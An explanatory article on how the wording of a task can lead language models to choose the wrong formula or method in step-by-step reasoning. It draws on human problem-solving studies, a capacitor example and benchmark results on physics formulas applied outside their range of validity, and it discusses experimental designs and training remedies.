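# How the wording of a task misleads the step-by-step reasoning of language models

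## What does it mean for wording to mislead a model's reasoning?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, solve many problems by writing out intermediate steps before they give an answer. Early on, the model has to choose a formula, an operation or an approach. A word, a number or a familiar phrase in the task can lead it to choose the wrong one, and then its answer will be wrong even if it carries out the later steps correctly. Researchers have looked for such errors in physics, school arithmetic, questions that link several facts, and everyday decisions. One proposed remedy is strategy-first prompting, which means instructing the model to name a method, principle or plan before it starts solving. The claim that this prevents the error goes back to a single capacitor problem in a 2024 paper.

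### How a model produces its steps

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in *Speech and Language Processing* with the words "So long and thanks for". Their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, while a word like "of" is very unlikely. To generate text, the model picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and computes new probabilities for the longer text. Once "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. Models actually predict tokens, which are words or parts of words. English tokens mostly match whole words, but the German word *Energieinhalt* is split into three tokens.

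The user's text is the prompt, and the model's reply continues it. Each new token depends on the prompt and everything the model has written so far.

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. Many models now have a thinking mode, in which they write a long chain of thought before they reply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) links these steps to particular gains in mathematics, coding and science. It also calls the abilities of leading systems "jagged", because they excel on difficult benchmarks but fail at some basic tasks. Writing steps helps partly because later steps can use each intermediate result, but this also means that an early error, such as a wrong formula in the first line, can carry into the steps that follow.

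### Why cues usually work

Method selection is the step, stated or not, at which a solver chooses a formula, operation or approach. A surface cue is a word, number or phrasing that suggests a method but doesn't establish that the method applies. For example, "altogether" suggests addition. A short distance suggests walking, even when the errand is to a car wash and the car has to be there. The need to bring the car is a hidden constraint, which is an unstated requirement that rules out the suggested answer.

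Relying on cues is mostly sensible. *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981) describes an earlier finding that college students can sometimes identify the type of an algebra problem from its first phrase. Someone who hears "a river steamer" can guess that the problem will compare travel upstream and downstream, and will usually be right.

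Training similarly encourages language models to use cues. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) studied the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, although it uses the same words. In a standard training set, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples that support the shortcut "same words, so implied" and 261 that contradict it. A model that learns the shortcut is therefore right on about nine in ten of those examples. The four models they tested were almost always right when the shortcut gave the correct answer. On examples where it failed, most scores were below 10%, although random guessing would score 50%.

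Those models were small by present standards, and larger models and longer training partly removed the habit. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, measured it as accuracy on examples where the shortcut works minus accuracy on examples where it fails. For RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, the gap on the same sentence task was 89.7 points in a smaller version after brief training and 4.2 points in a larger version after longer training. Ordinary test scores on that task rose only from 85.9% to 89.3%. On a second task, recognising paraphrases, the larger version still had a gap of 70.9 points after the longer training. A model can therefore stop relying on one shortcut but still rely on another, and a good overall score does not show which.

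### Two precedents in people

Psychologists studied the same weakness in human solvers long before language models existed. Chi and colleagues gave 24 textbook mechanics problems to eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. The students grouped the problems by how they would solve them, without using pencil or paper. All eight undergraduates grouped two problems about rotating disks together, and seven paired two problems with a block on an inclined plane. Six of the eight doctoral students paired problems that look different but can be solved with the same law, such as conservation of energy.

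The experts used the wording too. In a separate task, students at both levels circled the words that helped them judge how hard a problem was, and the experts' choices were almost always a subset of the novices'. But the two groups used the words differently. One expert read that a block "is dropped from a height" and thought at once of conservation of energy. The expert treated this as a hypothesis and checked the rest of the problem for signs that the law would hold, such as a definite end state and no loss of energy to friction.

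The split between experts and novices is less clear than it first looked. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre's *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices* also found that experts judge mainly by underlying principle, but misleading surface similarity clearly hurt their performance. Mason and Singh's *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses* repeated the original exercise with three whole classes and got contrasting results.

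The other precedent concerns habit. In 1942 the psychologist A. S. Luchins asked people to measure out an amount of water with three jars, A, B and C. *Mind the Trap* (Greenberg, Reiner and Meiran, 2012) used problems adapted from that work. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100, the solution is B − A − 2C, or 127 − 21 − 3 − 3. After a run of problems that all need this rule, people get one with jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20. The practised rule still works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 is 20, but people who use it out of habit miss the much simpler A − C, or 23 − 3. *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (Shulman, 1951) reports that in one of Luchins's studies, 77% of college freshmen's solutions to the first two such problems used the long rule.

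Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, gave 81 undergraduates different amounts of practice. With no practice, 76% used the short method on both of the first two problems that allowed it. This fell to 27% after five practice problems and zero after ten. Yet 79 of the 81 students got both answers right. The habit leads to a wrong answer only when the long rule stops working, as with jars of 14, 39 and 8 and a target of 6. On a problem of that type, 95% of the students with no practice succeeded, compared with 43% of those who had done 40 practice problems.

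### Four faults behind one wrong answer

The jars example shows that a right answer can hide a poor choice of method. A wrong answer can also leave the model's mistake unclear. A model might be given this invented problem: "A cyclist's usual speed is 20 km/h. She rides half the distance of a trip at 10 km/h and the other half at 30 km/h. What is her average speed for the trip?" If the trip is 60 km long, the first half takes three hours and the second takes one, so her average speed is 60 km divided by four hours, or 15 km/h. If the model answers 20, at least four different faults could have produced that number.

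- The cue selected the wrong method. "Average" next to two numbers suggested adding them and halving the sum. The model can produce the right formula, total distance over total time, and would have done so under other wording.
- The model used a distractor, a statement that is irrelevant to the answer but looks usable. Here it copied the usual speed.
- The model never recalled the right formula. Adding and halving is all it can offer for a problem of this kind, however the question is put.
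- The model carried out the right method badly. It set up total distance over total time, forgot the hour for the second half, and divided 60 by three.

Reading the chain of thought can help, because it will often show a copied 20 or a missing hour. But a model that followed the cue and one that lacked the formula may write the same steps, adding 10 and 30 and dividing by two. To tell these faults apart, one has to change the task and see how the answer changes. The table gives the answer each fault would produce if the model repeated it consistently.

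| | Original | Speeds changed to 20 and 30 | Usual speed deleted | "Average" reworded | "Half the time" for "half the distance" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 15 | 24 | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| Cue selected the method | 20 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Distractor used | 20 | 20 | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| Formula never recalled | 20 | 25 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Method carried out badly | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

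Changing the speeds shows whether the model copied a number or left out the hour. But a model misled by the cue word and a model that lacks the formula would both still answer 25. To tell these two apart, we can remove the cue word, for example by asking what steady speed would have covered the trip in the same time. If the model now answers 15, it had the formula all along.

The problem in the last column forms a minimal pair with the original, meaning two versions of a task that differ in one small fact that changes the correct answer. When she rides at each speed for half the time, adding and halving is the right method, and three of the four faulty solvers get full marks. A test made only of such problems would not reveal their faults. Given both versions, a model that follows the cue passes one and fails the other, while a model that is weak at arithmetic in general should do badly on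 both. The gap between the two scores, like the difference Bandel and colleagues computed, helps distinguish these cases. For tasks with a hidden constraint, the corresponding measure is selectivity, which is how much more often a model picks the constrained answer when the constraint applies than when it does not.

Real tests are harder to interpret than the examples in the table. A model draws its words from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same question differently when asked twice, and a single pair of questions proves little. Small changes to a question can also alter more than intended. The half-distance version needs more arithmetic than the half-time one, and the question without "average" nearly states the definition, so the hint might partly explain a better answer.

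Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address part of this with a larger design in *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*. They study the standard formula, the textbook formula usually applied to a type of problem, and its regime of validity, the range of physical conditions in which it holds. For example, a small rise in carbon dioxide warms the planet roughly in proportion to the amount added, but that approximation is too crude for a doubling. For each of 72 physical mechanisms, they wrote four versions of a problem that differ by one sentence. The standard formula holds in one version and fails in the other three. One of those three also supplies the correct formula, and another only warns that the standard formula does not apply.

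Supplying the formula tests whether the model can do the calculation reliably. The warning tests whether the model failed only because it had not noticed the change in conditions. Ran and colleagues also check whether a wrong answer falls within 2% of what the standard formula would give. Such a match indicates that the model used that formula, just as an answer of 25 in the cycling problem indicates that it took the simple average.

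This evidence doesn't fully distinguish a model that knew the right formula but didn't use it from one that never knew it, since supplying the formula helps both. To tell them apart, Ran and colleagues had two smaller models attempt each failing-case problem 64 times and counted how often they answered correctly. A model that occasionally succeeds presumably knows the formula but usually uses another. However, a correct answer can be misleading evidence that the model knows the formula. When the researchers reran some of the rare successes with new numbers, only about half were still correct.

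## What does the capacitor example show?

In *Strategic Chain-of-Thought* (2024), Wang, Zhao and colleagues gave a language model the same physics problem under two prompts. The problem asks how much work it takes to charge a 10-microfarad capacitor to 100 volts. Under a standard chain-of-thought prompt, the model wrote the formula as W = k×V×C and answered 0.09 joules. Under a strategy-first prompt, it wrote E = ½CV² and correctly answered 0.05 joules. Wang and colleagues explain that the plain chain of thought "could be misled by specific phrases", and give "capacitor" as an example.

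The second answer is clearly better than the first, but the explanation is much less certain. To judge it, we need to know what kind of mistake W = k×V×C is.

### Where ½CV² comes from

A capacitor stores energy by holding opposite charges on two conductors, often a pair of metal plates with a gap between them. Its capacitance is the charge it holds per volt (C = Q/V). A 10-microfarad capacitor holds 10 millionths of a coulomb (the unit of charge) for each volt between its plates. One volt is one joule of energy per coulomb, so moving a charge across a fixed voltage takes work equal to the charge times the voltage.

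While a capacitor charges, however, the voltage isn't fixed. The first bit of charge crosses almost no voltage, and the last bit crosses nearly the full 100 volts. The derivation in UCF's *Energy Stored in a Capacitor*, a textbook chapter, therefore adds up the work in very small steps. When the plates already hold a charge q, the voltage between them is q/C, and moving a little more charge dq takes

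dW = V dq = (q/C) dq

Adding these amounts from zero up to the final charge Q gives

W = ∫₀^Q (q/C) dq = Q²/2C = ½CV²

where the last step uses Q = CV. For this problem, that is ½ × 0.00001 × 100², or 0.05 joules. There is also a quick way to check it. The voltage rises steadily with the charge from 0 to 100, so it averages 50 volts, and 50 volts times the total charge of 0.001 coulombs is again 0.05 joules.

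A student who forgets that the voltage rises will multiply the whole charge by 100 volts and get 0.1 joules. Nave, in *Energy Stored on a Capacitor*, notes that one might expect this answer from the definition of voltage. A battery that charges the capacitor through a resistor does supply 0.1 joules, or CV², because it delivers all the charge at its full voltage. In *Storing Energy in a Capacitor*, Nave explains that half of this energy is lost as heat, whatever the resistance. Someone who took "work" to mean the battery's output could therefore defend 0.1 joules, although UCF follows the usual convention and equates the work of charging with the energy stored.

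### An invented formula

The model's answer of 0.09 joules fits neither question. V×C is 100 × 0.00001, or 0.001 coulombs of charge. Multiplying a charge by a voltage gives an energy, because electric potential is energy per unit charge. ComPADRE's *The energy stored in a capacitor* uses the same fact to derive the form of the energy formula. For W = k×V×C to give 0.09 joules, k would have to be 90 volts. No constant of nature has that value, and it doesn't appear in the problem.

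Setting k to 50 volts would give the right answer in the same form, but 50 is half of the 100 volts in this problem, so k would have to change whenever the voltage did. In an example from UCF, a heart defibrillator stores 400 joules in an 8-microfarad capacitor at 10,000 volts. With k fixed at 90 volts, the model's formula would give 7.2 joules.

So the model made the formula up. Wang and colleagues describe the error as selecting an incorrect formula, which sounds as though the model chose a real formula that was wrong for the problem. That is a different fault, which Ran and colleagues study in cases where a standard formula is used outside its regime of validity. *PRL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of problems from physics research, classes an inappropriate choice of formula as a conceptual error and "introducing unreal formulas" as a derivation error.

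The k may come from electrostatics, where it usually stands for Coulomb's constant, about 9 × 10⁹ in standard units. *Physics Reasoner* (Pang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models often confuse this constant with the permittivity of free space when they calculate electric fields. Coulomb's constant would account for the 9 in 0.09 but not for the size of the answer, since 9 × 10⁹ times 0.001 is nine million. The model's printed steps go straight from the formula to the result without giving a value for k, so this explanation is a guess.

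### Did the word "capacitor" mislead the model?

The difficulty with this explanation is that the word "capacitor" points to the right formula. Without it, a solver would have to infer the type of device from the units alone. In the successful answer, the model also started from this word, writing that it was using "the capacitor charging formula" and then stating ½CV².

The strategy-first prompt gives another reason to doubt that attention to a keyword caused the error. Wang and colleagues' version for physics instructs the model to identify keywords and try to recall their meanings. If attention to a keyword were the cause, this instruction should have made the error more likely. This evidence isn't decisive, because the prompt also instructs the model to list relevant formulas and choose among them, which might have outweighed any harm.

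Technical words also seem to mostly help a newer model, GPT-5.2. Jang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, gave it twelve physics tasks, with 50 sets of numbers for each. In two of the tasks, the model had to work out how a capacitor charges over time, and it got all 100 attempts right. The researchers then replaced the technical vocabulary with made-up names and left the mathematics unchanged. Accuracy across the twelve tasks fell from 85.0% to 10.2%.

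Jang and colleagues conclude that the model recognises which formula to use from the words instead of working it out from the structure of the problem. I think that goes too far if "reasoning" means something a person could do, because a physicist who sees only unnamed quantities can't tell which law connects them either. The made-up names removed necessary information along with the cue. Still, the technical words clearly helped this model much more than they hurt it.

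A more plausible version of Wang and colleagues' reading starts with Q = CV, the definition of capacitance. This is probably the formula most closely tied to the word "capacitor", and the model's invented formula contains the product CV. The word might have led the model to recall Q = CV, and the model might then have put a W in front and added a k to make it look like a formula for work.

Failed recall explains the same formula equally well. A model that only partly recalls ½CV² can produce an answer that includes C and V but gets the rest wrong. Pang and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model had to find the charge on a cylinder from the electric field at its surface. The model multiplied the field by the permittivity of free space but left out the cylinder's area. They attribute this error to a lack of knowledge, and the word "cylinder" is unlikely to have misled the model.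 As with the cyclist's average speed, the written steps alone can't confirm that explanation.

If a word did mislead the model, it could as easily have been "work" as "capacitor". In the failed attempt, the model wrote of "work done by a capacitor" and used the symbol W, while in the successful one it used E, the symbol for energy. Textbooks usually present ½CV² as a formula for stored energy.

One pair of answers can't settle any of this. Wang and colleagues don't present a version of the problem without the word "capacitor", and they don't say which of their ten models produced the answers. The two prompts also differ in more than the request for a strategy. The longer one casts the model as a careful expert and includes advice on applying a different formula, the one for potential energy. They also ran their main experiments with the models set to always choose the most probable next token,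 so when two formulas are almost equally probable, any small change to the prompt can switch the answer from one to the other.

### An experiment that would decide

The main obstacle to testing the effect of the word "capacitor" is that deleting it also deletes information. A fair test would first describe the device in other words: "Two metal plates face each other across a gap. They hold 10 microcoulombs of charge for every volt between them. How much work does it take to charge them from zero to 100 volts?" The answer is still 0.05 joules. A second version would add only the sentence "The plates form a capacitor." Any consistent difference in how a model responds to the two versions would come from that sentence.

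Other comparisons would help to rule out alternative explanations. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length, Problem Types* (2025) reports that models perform badly even when researchers replace irrelevant nouns, so the experiment needs a control with a harmless change of wording, such as moving the plates from a laboratory to a workshop. The researchers could also test the plain prompt with only the strategy-first prompt's instruction to identify keywords added. The table lists the predictions of three explanations.

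| Change to the task | "Capacitor" misleads the model | The model fails to recall ½CV² | Any rewording can tip the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "The plates form a capacitor" | Accuracy falls | Accuracy rises or stays the same | Accuracy moves in no consistent direction |
| Replace "laboratory" with "workshop" | No change | No change | Accuracy moves about as much as when the word "capacitor" is added |
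| Add "identify keywords" to the plain prompt | Accuracy falls | Accuracy rises or stays the same | Accuracy moves in no consistent direction |
| Add a list of formulas that includes Q = CV and ½CV² | The model often still builds on Q = CV | Accuracy rises sharply | Accuracy moves in no consistent direction |

The list of formulas helps distinguish failing to remember a formula from failing to choose it. Ran and colleagues did something similar with 17 physical mechanisms on which the model DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 23%. A handbook of 60 formulas, including the right one, raised its accuracy to 54%, and the right formula alone raised it to 97%. The handbook helped, but the model still often failed when it had to choose the formula. The capacitor experiment should likewise include a version that supplies only ½CV², to confirm that the model can do the arithmetic.

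Researchers should also ask the model directly for the energy stored in a charged capacitor. If it reliably gives ½CV² when asked directly but not in the problem, it has learned the formula and fails to use it. If it never gives the formula, it may still have learned it, so the test is inconclusive.

Two other tests look useful but would be harder to interpret. Replacing "work" with "energy" would check the other suspect word, but an improvement could also mean that "energy" had helped the model remember the textbook formula. *CogMath* (2025) scrambles the word order within each clause of a problem, on the reasoning that a model that still gives the original answer is probably relying on keywords. The capacitor problem is so short that a careful reader could reconstruct it from the scrambled words, so the same answer would be weak evidence that the model relied on keywords.

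The choice of model also matters, because a current leading model might make no mistakes to study. In *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026), conceptual errors dominate among weaker models and are uncommon among the strongest. Nine of the ten models that Wang and colleagues used are public, so the first step is to find out which of them still get the problem wrong. Each version of the problem should then be run many times, with random sampling and varied capacitances and voltages. Similar problems about a stretched spring (½kx²) or a current in a coil (½LI²) would show whether the trouble is specific to capacitors.

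Finally, the researchers could repeat the two plate descriptions under the strategy-first prompt. If "capacitor" lowers accuracy under the plain prompt and the strategy-first prompt prevents this, the accuracy gap between the two versions should shrink. If the strategy-first prompt mainly helps the model remember formulas, accuracy should rise on both versions.

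## How often do models use a familiar physics formula where it does not apply?

The capacitor answer used a formula that no textbook contains. Physicists also worry about models making the less obvious mistake of using a well-known formula where it no longer holds. In *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2026) warn that models may fall back on textbook approximations such as the ideal gas law without checking that they are valid. Their paper doesn't measure how often this happens, but Ran and colleagues do so for 72 mechanisms from atmospheric science and neighbouring fields.

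Each problem has four versions. The standard formula is valid in one, and a replacement formula applies in the other three. The researchers kept a problem only if the standard formula came within 2% of the correct answer where it was valid and missed by at least 15% where it was not. Every version includes all the quantities the replacement formula needs. With 20 pairs of settings for each mechanism, there are 5,760 problems. The models answered by writing a short program, which the researchers ran, so arithmetic mistakes should have had little effect. Answers within 5% of the true value counted as correct.

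### Doubling carbon dioxide

Radiative forcing is the change in the planet's energy balance, in watts per square metre (W/m²), that follows when the amount of a gas in the air changes. For carbon dioxide it grows with the logarithm of the concentration:

F = 5.35 × ln(C/C₀)

Here C₀ is the starting concentration and C the new one. The growth slows because carbon dioxide already absorbs nearly all the radiation at the wavelengths where it absorbs best. Close to C₀ the curve is almost straight, with a slope of 5.35/C₀, so for small changes one can use a simpler formula:

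F ≈ 5.35 × (C − C₀)/C₀

Suppose the concentration starts at 280 parts per million and rises to 290. The straight line gives 0.191 W/m² and the logarithm gives 0.188, a difference of less than 2%. If the concentration doubles to 560, the straight line gives 5.35 × 1 = 5.35 W/m², while the logarithm gives 5.35 × ln 2 = 3.71. The straight line is now 44% too high, although the question is worded the same way except for the size of the rise.

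Another problem is to calculate how much snow melts when a snowpack absorbs a given amount of heat. The standard formula divides the heat by the amount needed to melt each unit of snow and gives 38.9 mm of meltwater. But this snowpack is below freezing, so some of the heat has to warm it to 0 °C first, and the correct answer is 28.2 mm.

A third example concerns weather radar, which measures how fast the wind moves towards or away from it. The radar can display only a limited range of speeds, and a speed outside that range wraps around to the other end of the scale, as a clock goes from 12 back to 1. The standard treatment assumes that the radar displays the true speed, which here is 21.0 metres per second, but it displays −7.88, as if the wind were blowing the opposite way.

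### How much accuracy the models lose

Ran and colleagues tested nine models that anyone can download, seven of them with and without thinking mode. All 16 configurations were less accurate where the familiar formula does not apply than where it does. The gap ranged from 13 percentage points for Gemma 4 31B with thinking to 57 for the much smaller Gemma 4 E4B without it. These figures exclude three mechanisms that the researchers later reworded, and including them would make every gap slightly larger. Leading models run without thinking also did worse where the formula does not apply, by 12 points for GPT-5.5, 20 for GPT-5.4, 28 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 32 for MiniMax-M3.

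A drop in accuracy could also occur because the replacement formulas are harder to calculate with, but the wrong answers indicate that models often used the standard formula. Across the open configurations, 32% to 69% of wrong answers outside the regime were within 2% of the standard formula's value, and for DeepSeek V4 Flash the share was 46%. Few of these matches are likely to be coincidences, and the count excludes cases where a model started from the standard formula and then made a second mistake. Difficult arithmetic isn't the main cause of the drop, because supplying the right formula closed most of the gap, while a bare warning did little.

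On a nearly identical set of problems, DeepSeek V4 Flash with thinking turned off got about two thirds of the outside versions right. If 46% of its errors match the standard formula, it gave that formula's answer to about 15% of the problems where the formula fails. This is a rough estimate for one model, and the rate for everyday physics questions is probably lower because Ran and colleagues deliberately included many uncommon formulas.

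The errors also cluster by mechanism, which explains 44% of the variation in accuracy outside the regime. The researchers found no effect of subfield. For seven mechanisms, every open configuration that could solve the version inside the regime failed the one outside it at least half the time. These include the warming effect of methane, which grows with the square root of its concentration, and the pressure of water vapour in saturated air, which grows exponentially with temperature. A model that handles doubled carbon dioxide correctly may therefore still get methane wrong.

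Since the researchers wrote the 72 sets of problems themselves, they also tested models on textbook problems with one condition changed. On 54 such problems, a change that made the usual method invalid lowered accuracy by 12.7 points more than a change that left it valid, with a 95% interval from 4.4 to 21.3. An earlier set of 38 gave a similar difference, 11.1 points, but its interval just included zero. Both differences were in the same direction as in the main experiment, but smaller.

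Ran and colleagues calculated the answers that the original method would give to 280 altered textbook problems. The median error was 55%, and in 19 problems the answer was off by more than a factor of ten. A solver who always used the original method would make these errors, but models did not necessarily make them. The problems were also designed so that the original method's answer would differ from the correct one, so 55% isn't an estimate of the typical error in practice.

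### The condition changes, not the keyword

These results don't show that a particular word misled a model, because the versions of a problem differ in a physical condition, such as how much carbon dioxide rises, while the keywords stay the same. To test the effect of a keyword, one would have to change it and keep the physics fixed.

An earlier benchmark by the same group comes closer to doing that. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, collected 436 textbook problems and reworded each one five times without changing its meaning or numbers. Accuracy hardly changed, and no model showed a significant difference. Models had far more trouble when the researchers changed one condition in some of the problems so that the original method no longer worked. The weakest configuration failed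 36% of the altered problems whose originals it had solved, and the strongest failed 3%.

Problems that pushed an approximation beyond its valid range were the hardest kind, and the nine configurations together solved 42% of them. In the clearest case, seven of the nine gave the exact wrong value that the researchers had predicted.

So ordinary rephrasing did not cause these models' errors. But a rewording that keeps the meaning usually keeps the technical terms too, and a term like "settling speed" could still lead the models to use the standard formula.

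One problem in the benchmark contains something like a surface cue. The solver has to work out how pollution spreads on a "totally overcast night", which requires deciding how stable the air is. On a clear night the ground cools and the air above it becomes stable. Thick cloud holds back this cooling, so the air on an overcast night counts as neutral. DeepSeek-V4-pro classed it as stable, reasoning that night-time air must be. The word "night" seems to have suggested this rule, even though "totally overcast" ruled it out. However, Ran and colleagues present this single problem as an illustration, and they didn't compare it with a version that leaves out "night".

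GPT-5.5 made a different error on the same problem, even with thinking switched on. The problem specifies Turner's coefficients. The model wrote that it was using them but calculated with Briggs's, another common set.

### What thinking changed

In the open models, thinking mode didn't consistently narrow the gap between inside and outside problems, and it widened the gap in three of the seven models tested with and without it. This seems to conflict with another finding, that two leading models with thinking switched on scored 97% and 99% on 46 altered textbook problems. The table shows some of the results from Ran and colleagues. "Original" problems are the unchanged textbook problems, and "altered" ones are the same problems with one condition changed.

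| Model | Thinking | Accuracy on altered problems | Accuracy on original problems | Gap between inside and outside on the mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 8.8% | 27.2% | 31 points |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 28.9% | 54.4% | 53 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | Off | 71.1% | 77.2% | 28 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | On | 93.9% | 89.5% | 13 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Off | 56.5% | 69.6% | 28 points |
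| DeepSeek V4 Flash | On | 97.1% | 91.3% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | Off | 78.3% | 79.0% | 12 points |
| GPT-5.5 | On | 98.6% | 92.8% | Not tested |

(Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 31B attempted 38 of the 46 altered problems.)

Part of the conflict comes from comparing accuracy on the altered problems with the gap in accuracy between them and the originals. Thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the altered problems from 8.8% to 28.9%, but it raised accuracy on the originals by more points, so the gap grew from 18 to 26 points. Accuracy on the altered problems measures whether thinking helps with them, while the gap only measures whether it helps as much as it does on the originals.

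The two sets of problems also differ, since the 46 come from textbooks and the 72 mechanisms lean towards less common formulas. This difference can affect scores. With thinking, Gemma 4 31B solved 94% of the altered textbook problems it attempted but still lost 13 points outside the regime on the mechanisms. Thinking also removed most of the errors that DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.5 made on the textbook problems, but neither model attempted the mechanisms with thinking on, so their near-perfect textbook scores don't rule out a gap there.

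### Can training repair the errors?

The researchers also tried to train small open models, mainly Qwen3-8B, to avoid these errors. They tested reinforcement learning, worked examples and guidance from a teacher model. None of these methods put the formula in the question the model had to answer.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes eight programs for each problem. A program scores 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not, and training makes the programs that score above the group's average more likely in future. When all eight fail, none is above average, and the model learns nothing from them. If p is the chance that a single program is correct, the chance of getting a useful mixture of right and wrong programs is

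1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸

This is 57% when p is 10%, but only 4% when p is 0.5%, and zero when the model never succeeds.

Ran and colleagues counted a mechanism as learned if the model solved at least half of that mechanism's outside problems after training. Qwen3-8B learned 6 of the 32 mechanisms on which fewer than 0.5% of its attempts had succeeded before training, and all ten of those on which more than 10% had succeeded. Of the 14 mechanisms it had never solved in 1,280 attempts each, 13 stayed unlearned in every run that used reinforcement learning alone. A longer run covered eight unlearned mechanisms, and the model learned none of them. However, the slightly larger Qwen3.5-9B learned two of the five mechanisms it had never solved before training.

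Reinforcement learning still raised average scores. Qwen3.5-9B went from 35% to 55% on the 46 altered textbook problems, matching the far larger DeepSeek V4 Flash when neither used thinking. An average like this can hide that the model still cannot arrive at some formulas.

Worked examples helped with many of those formulas. The researchers took 17 mechanisms that Qwen3-8B had rarely solved and that reinforcement learning had failed to repair. They randomly assigned each one zero, one, two or four examples before a new round of reinforcement learning. To make an example, they told the model the right formula, had it write a program, checked the result and paired the program with the original question, which doesn't mention the formula. Across two runs, the model was 61 percentage points more accurate outside the regime where the familiar formula applies on mechanisms with examples than on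 those without (95% interval 39 to 83). Over the two runs combined, it learned 16 of 26 mechanisms with examples and none of the eight without.

The examples mostly helped by giving reinforcement learning a starting point. After a single example, the model was right only 3% of the time, but reinforcement learning raised this to 55%. Giving it the formula as a sentence instead of a program had little effect: the difference was 6.5 points, with an interval that includes zero. A repeat on another model, Ministral 3 8B, found a difference of 50 points but was too small to be conclusive. It included only three mechanisms without examples, and the model learned one of them anyway.

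The remaining method is distillation. The student was Qwen3-8B, and the teacher was a frozen copy of the same model that was given the correct formula. As the student wrote its program, training moved its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. The main test used seven mechanisms that the model had never solved alone but could solve when given the formula. Accuracy on them rose from 0% to 71%, because the student learned five of the seven. Accuracy stayed at 0% when the teacher was given no formula or the wrong one.

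The model could do the calculation, but it didn't produce the right formula in over a thousand attempts, and extra guidance helped only when it contained that formula. This looks more like a failure to recall the formula than like a cue leading the model away from one it could recall. It isn't proof, because a model may have learned a formula that it almost never uses. The test also covered only seven mechanisms in one small model, so we can't infer what happens in larger ones.

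It is also unclear how well models can apply the new formulas to other problems. On the 46 altered textbook problems, models trained with worked examples scored 19%, and models trained similarly without them scored 15%, a difference that could be due to chance. The distilled models scored below 10%. This was a weak test, because few of these problems may have required the formulas the models had just learned.

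### Better answers without better judgement

On the mechanisms that the models learned, accuracy inside the regime never fell by more than 10 points after training, and it often rose. So training did not teach the models to use the new formula everywhere, which would have made them fail the easy problems.

But a model can pass both versions without distinguishing between them if it always uses the logarithm, which is accurate for a small rise in carbon dioxide as well as a doubling. When Ran and colleagues asked the models whether the standard formula applied, reinforcement learning had made them slightly worse at telling the two cases apart, by about 10 points for Qwen3-8B and 15 for Qwen3.5-9B. The questions covered the same mechanisms that the models had learned to solve.

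The researchers then added a separate reward for correctly judging whether the formula applied. Compared with rewarding only the answer, this improved the judgement by 25 points for Qwen3-8B and 55 for Qwen3.5-9B, even on mechanisms not included in the training. But when the formula did not apply, none of the rewards raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on these new mechanisms by more than 9 points. The model had learned to recognise that a formula fails, but to answer correctly it also needed to know what to use instead.

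The errors that remained after training were also more uniform. Before training, 29.8% of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers outside the regime matched the standard formula. After training that rewarded correct answers, 74.5% did. Training removed many errors on the mechanisms that the model learned, so the two percentages cover different sets of mechanisms. The model may always have made this kind of error on the mechanisms it still got wrong, so the higher percentage doesn't mean that it used the standard formula more often.

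Selection may not be the whole explanation. On mechanisms the model hadn't trained on, where accuracy barely improved and there was less room for selection, the share rose by 20 points from 31%. Training with random rewards produced no such rise. The typical error among wrong answers also fell from 89% to 46%. A user who checks only whether a number looks plausible might find these errors harder to catch, although nobody has tested that.

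### When the problem overrules the textbook

Models can also use a familiar result when the problem explicitly asks for something else. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* calls it a "strong-prior" error when a model working on its quantum field theory benchmark replaces what the problem specifies, or what the model itself has derived, with a textbook formula or convention. The benchmark's problems are hard, but twelve of the 39 models scored above 95%, and GPT-6.1-Sol solved all 75.

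In one example, the problem asks for a conserved charge and fixes its scale by defining the transformation that produces it. Kimi-K3 derived the correct result,

Q/e + θeg/8π²

where Q and g are quantities defined in the problem, e is the coupling constant and θ is a parameter of the theory. It then multiplied everything by e, because that turns the first term into the usual electric charge, and gave the rescaled expression as its answer. The model had selected a suitable method and carried it out correctly, so here the familiar result took over at the end.

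Claude Opus 5 classified 23.4% of the wrong answers from the top-scoring half of the models as strong-prior errors, compared with 13.4% for the rest. The top half still made fewer of these errors overall, because it got only about 5% of its answers wrong, while the others got about a third wrong. Strong-prior errors therefore account for roughly 1% of all answers in the top half and 4% in the rest. They make up a larger share of the top half's wrong answers because other errors, especially conceptual ones, differ even more between the two groups.

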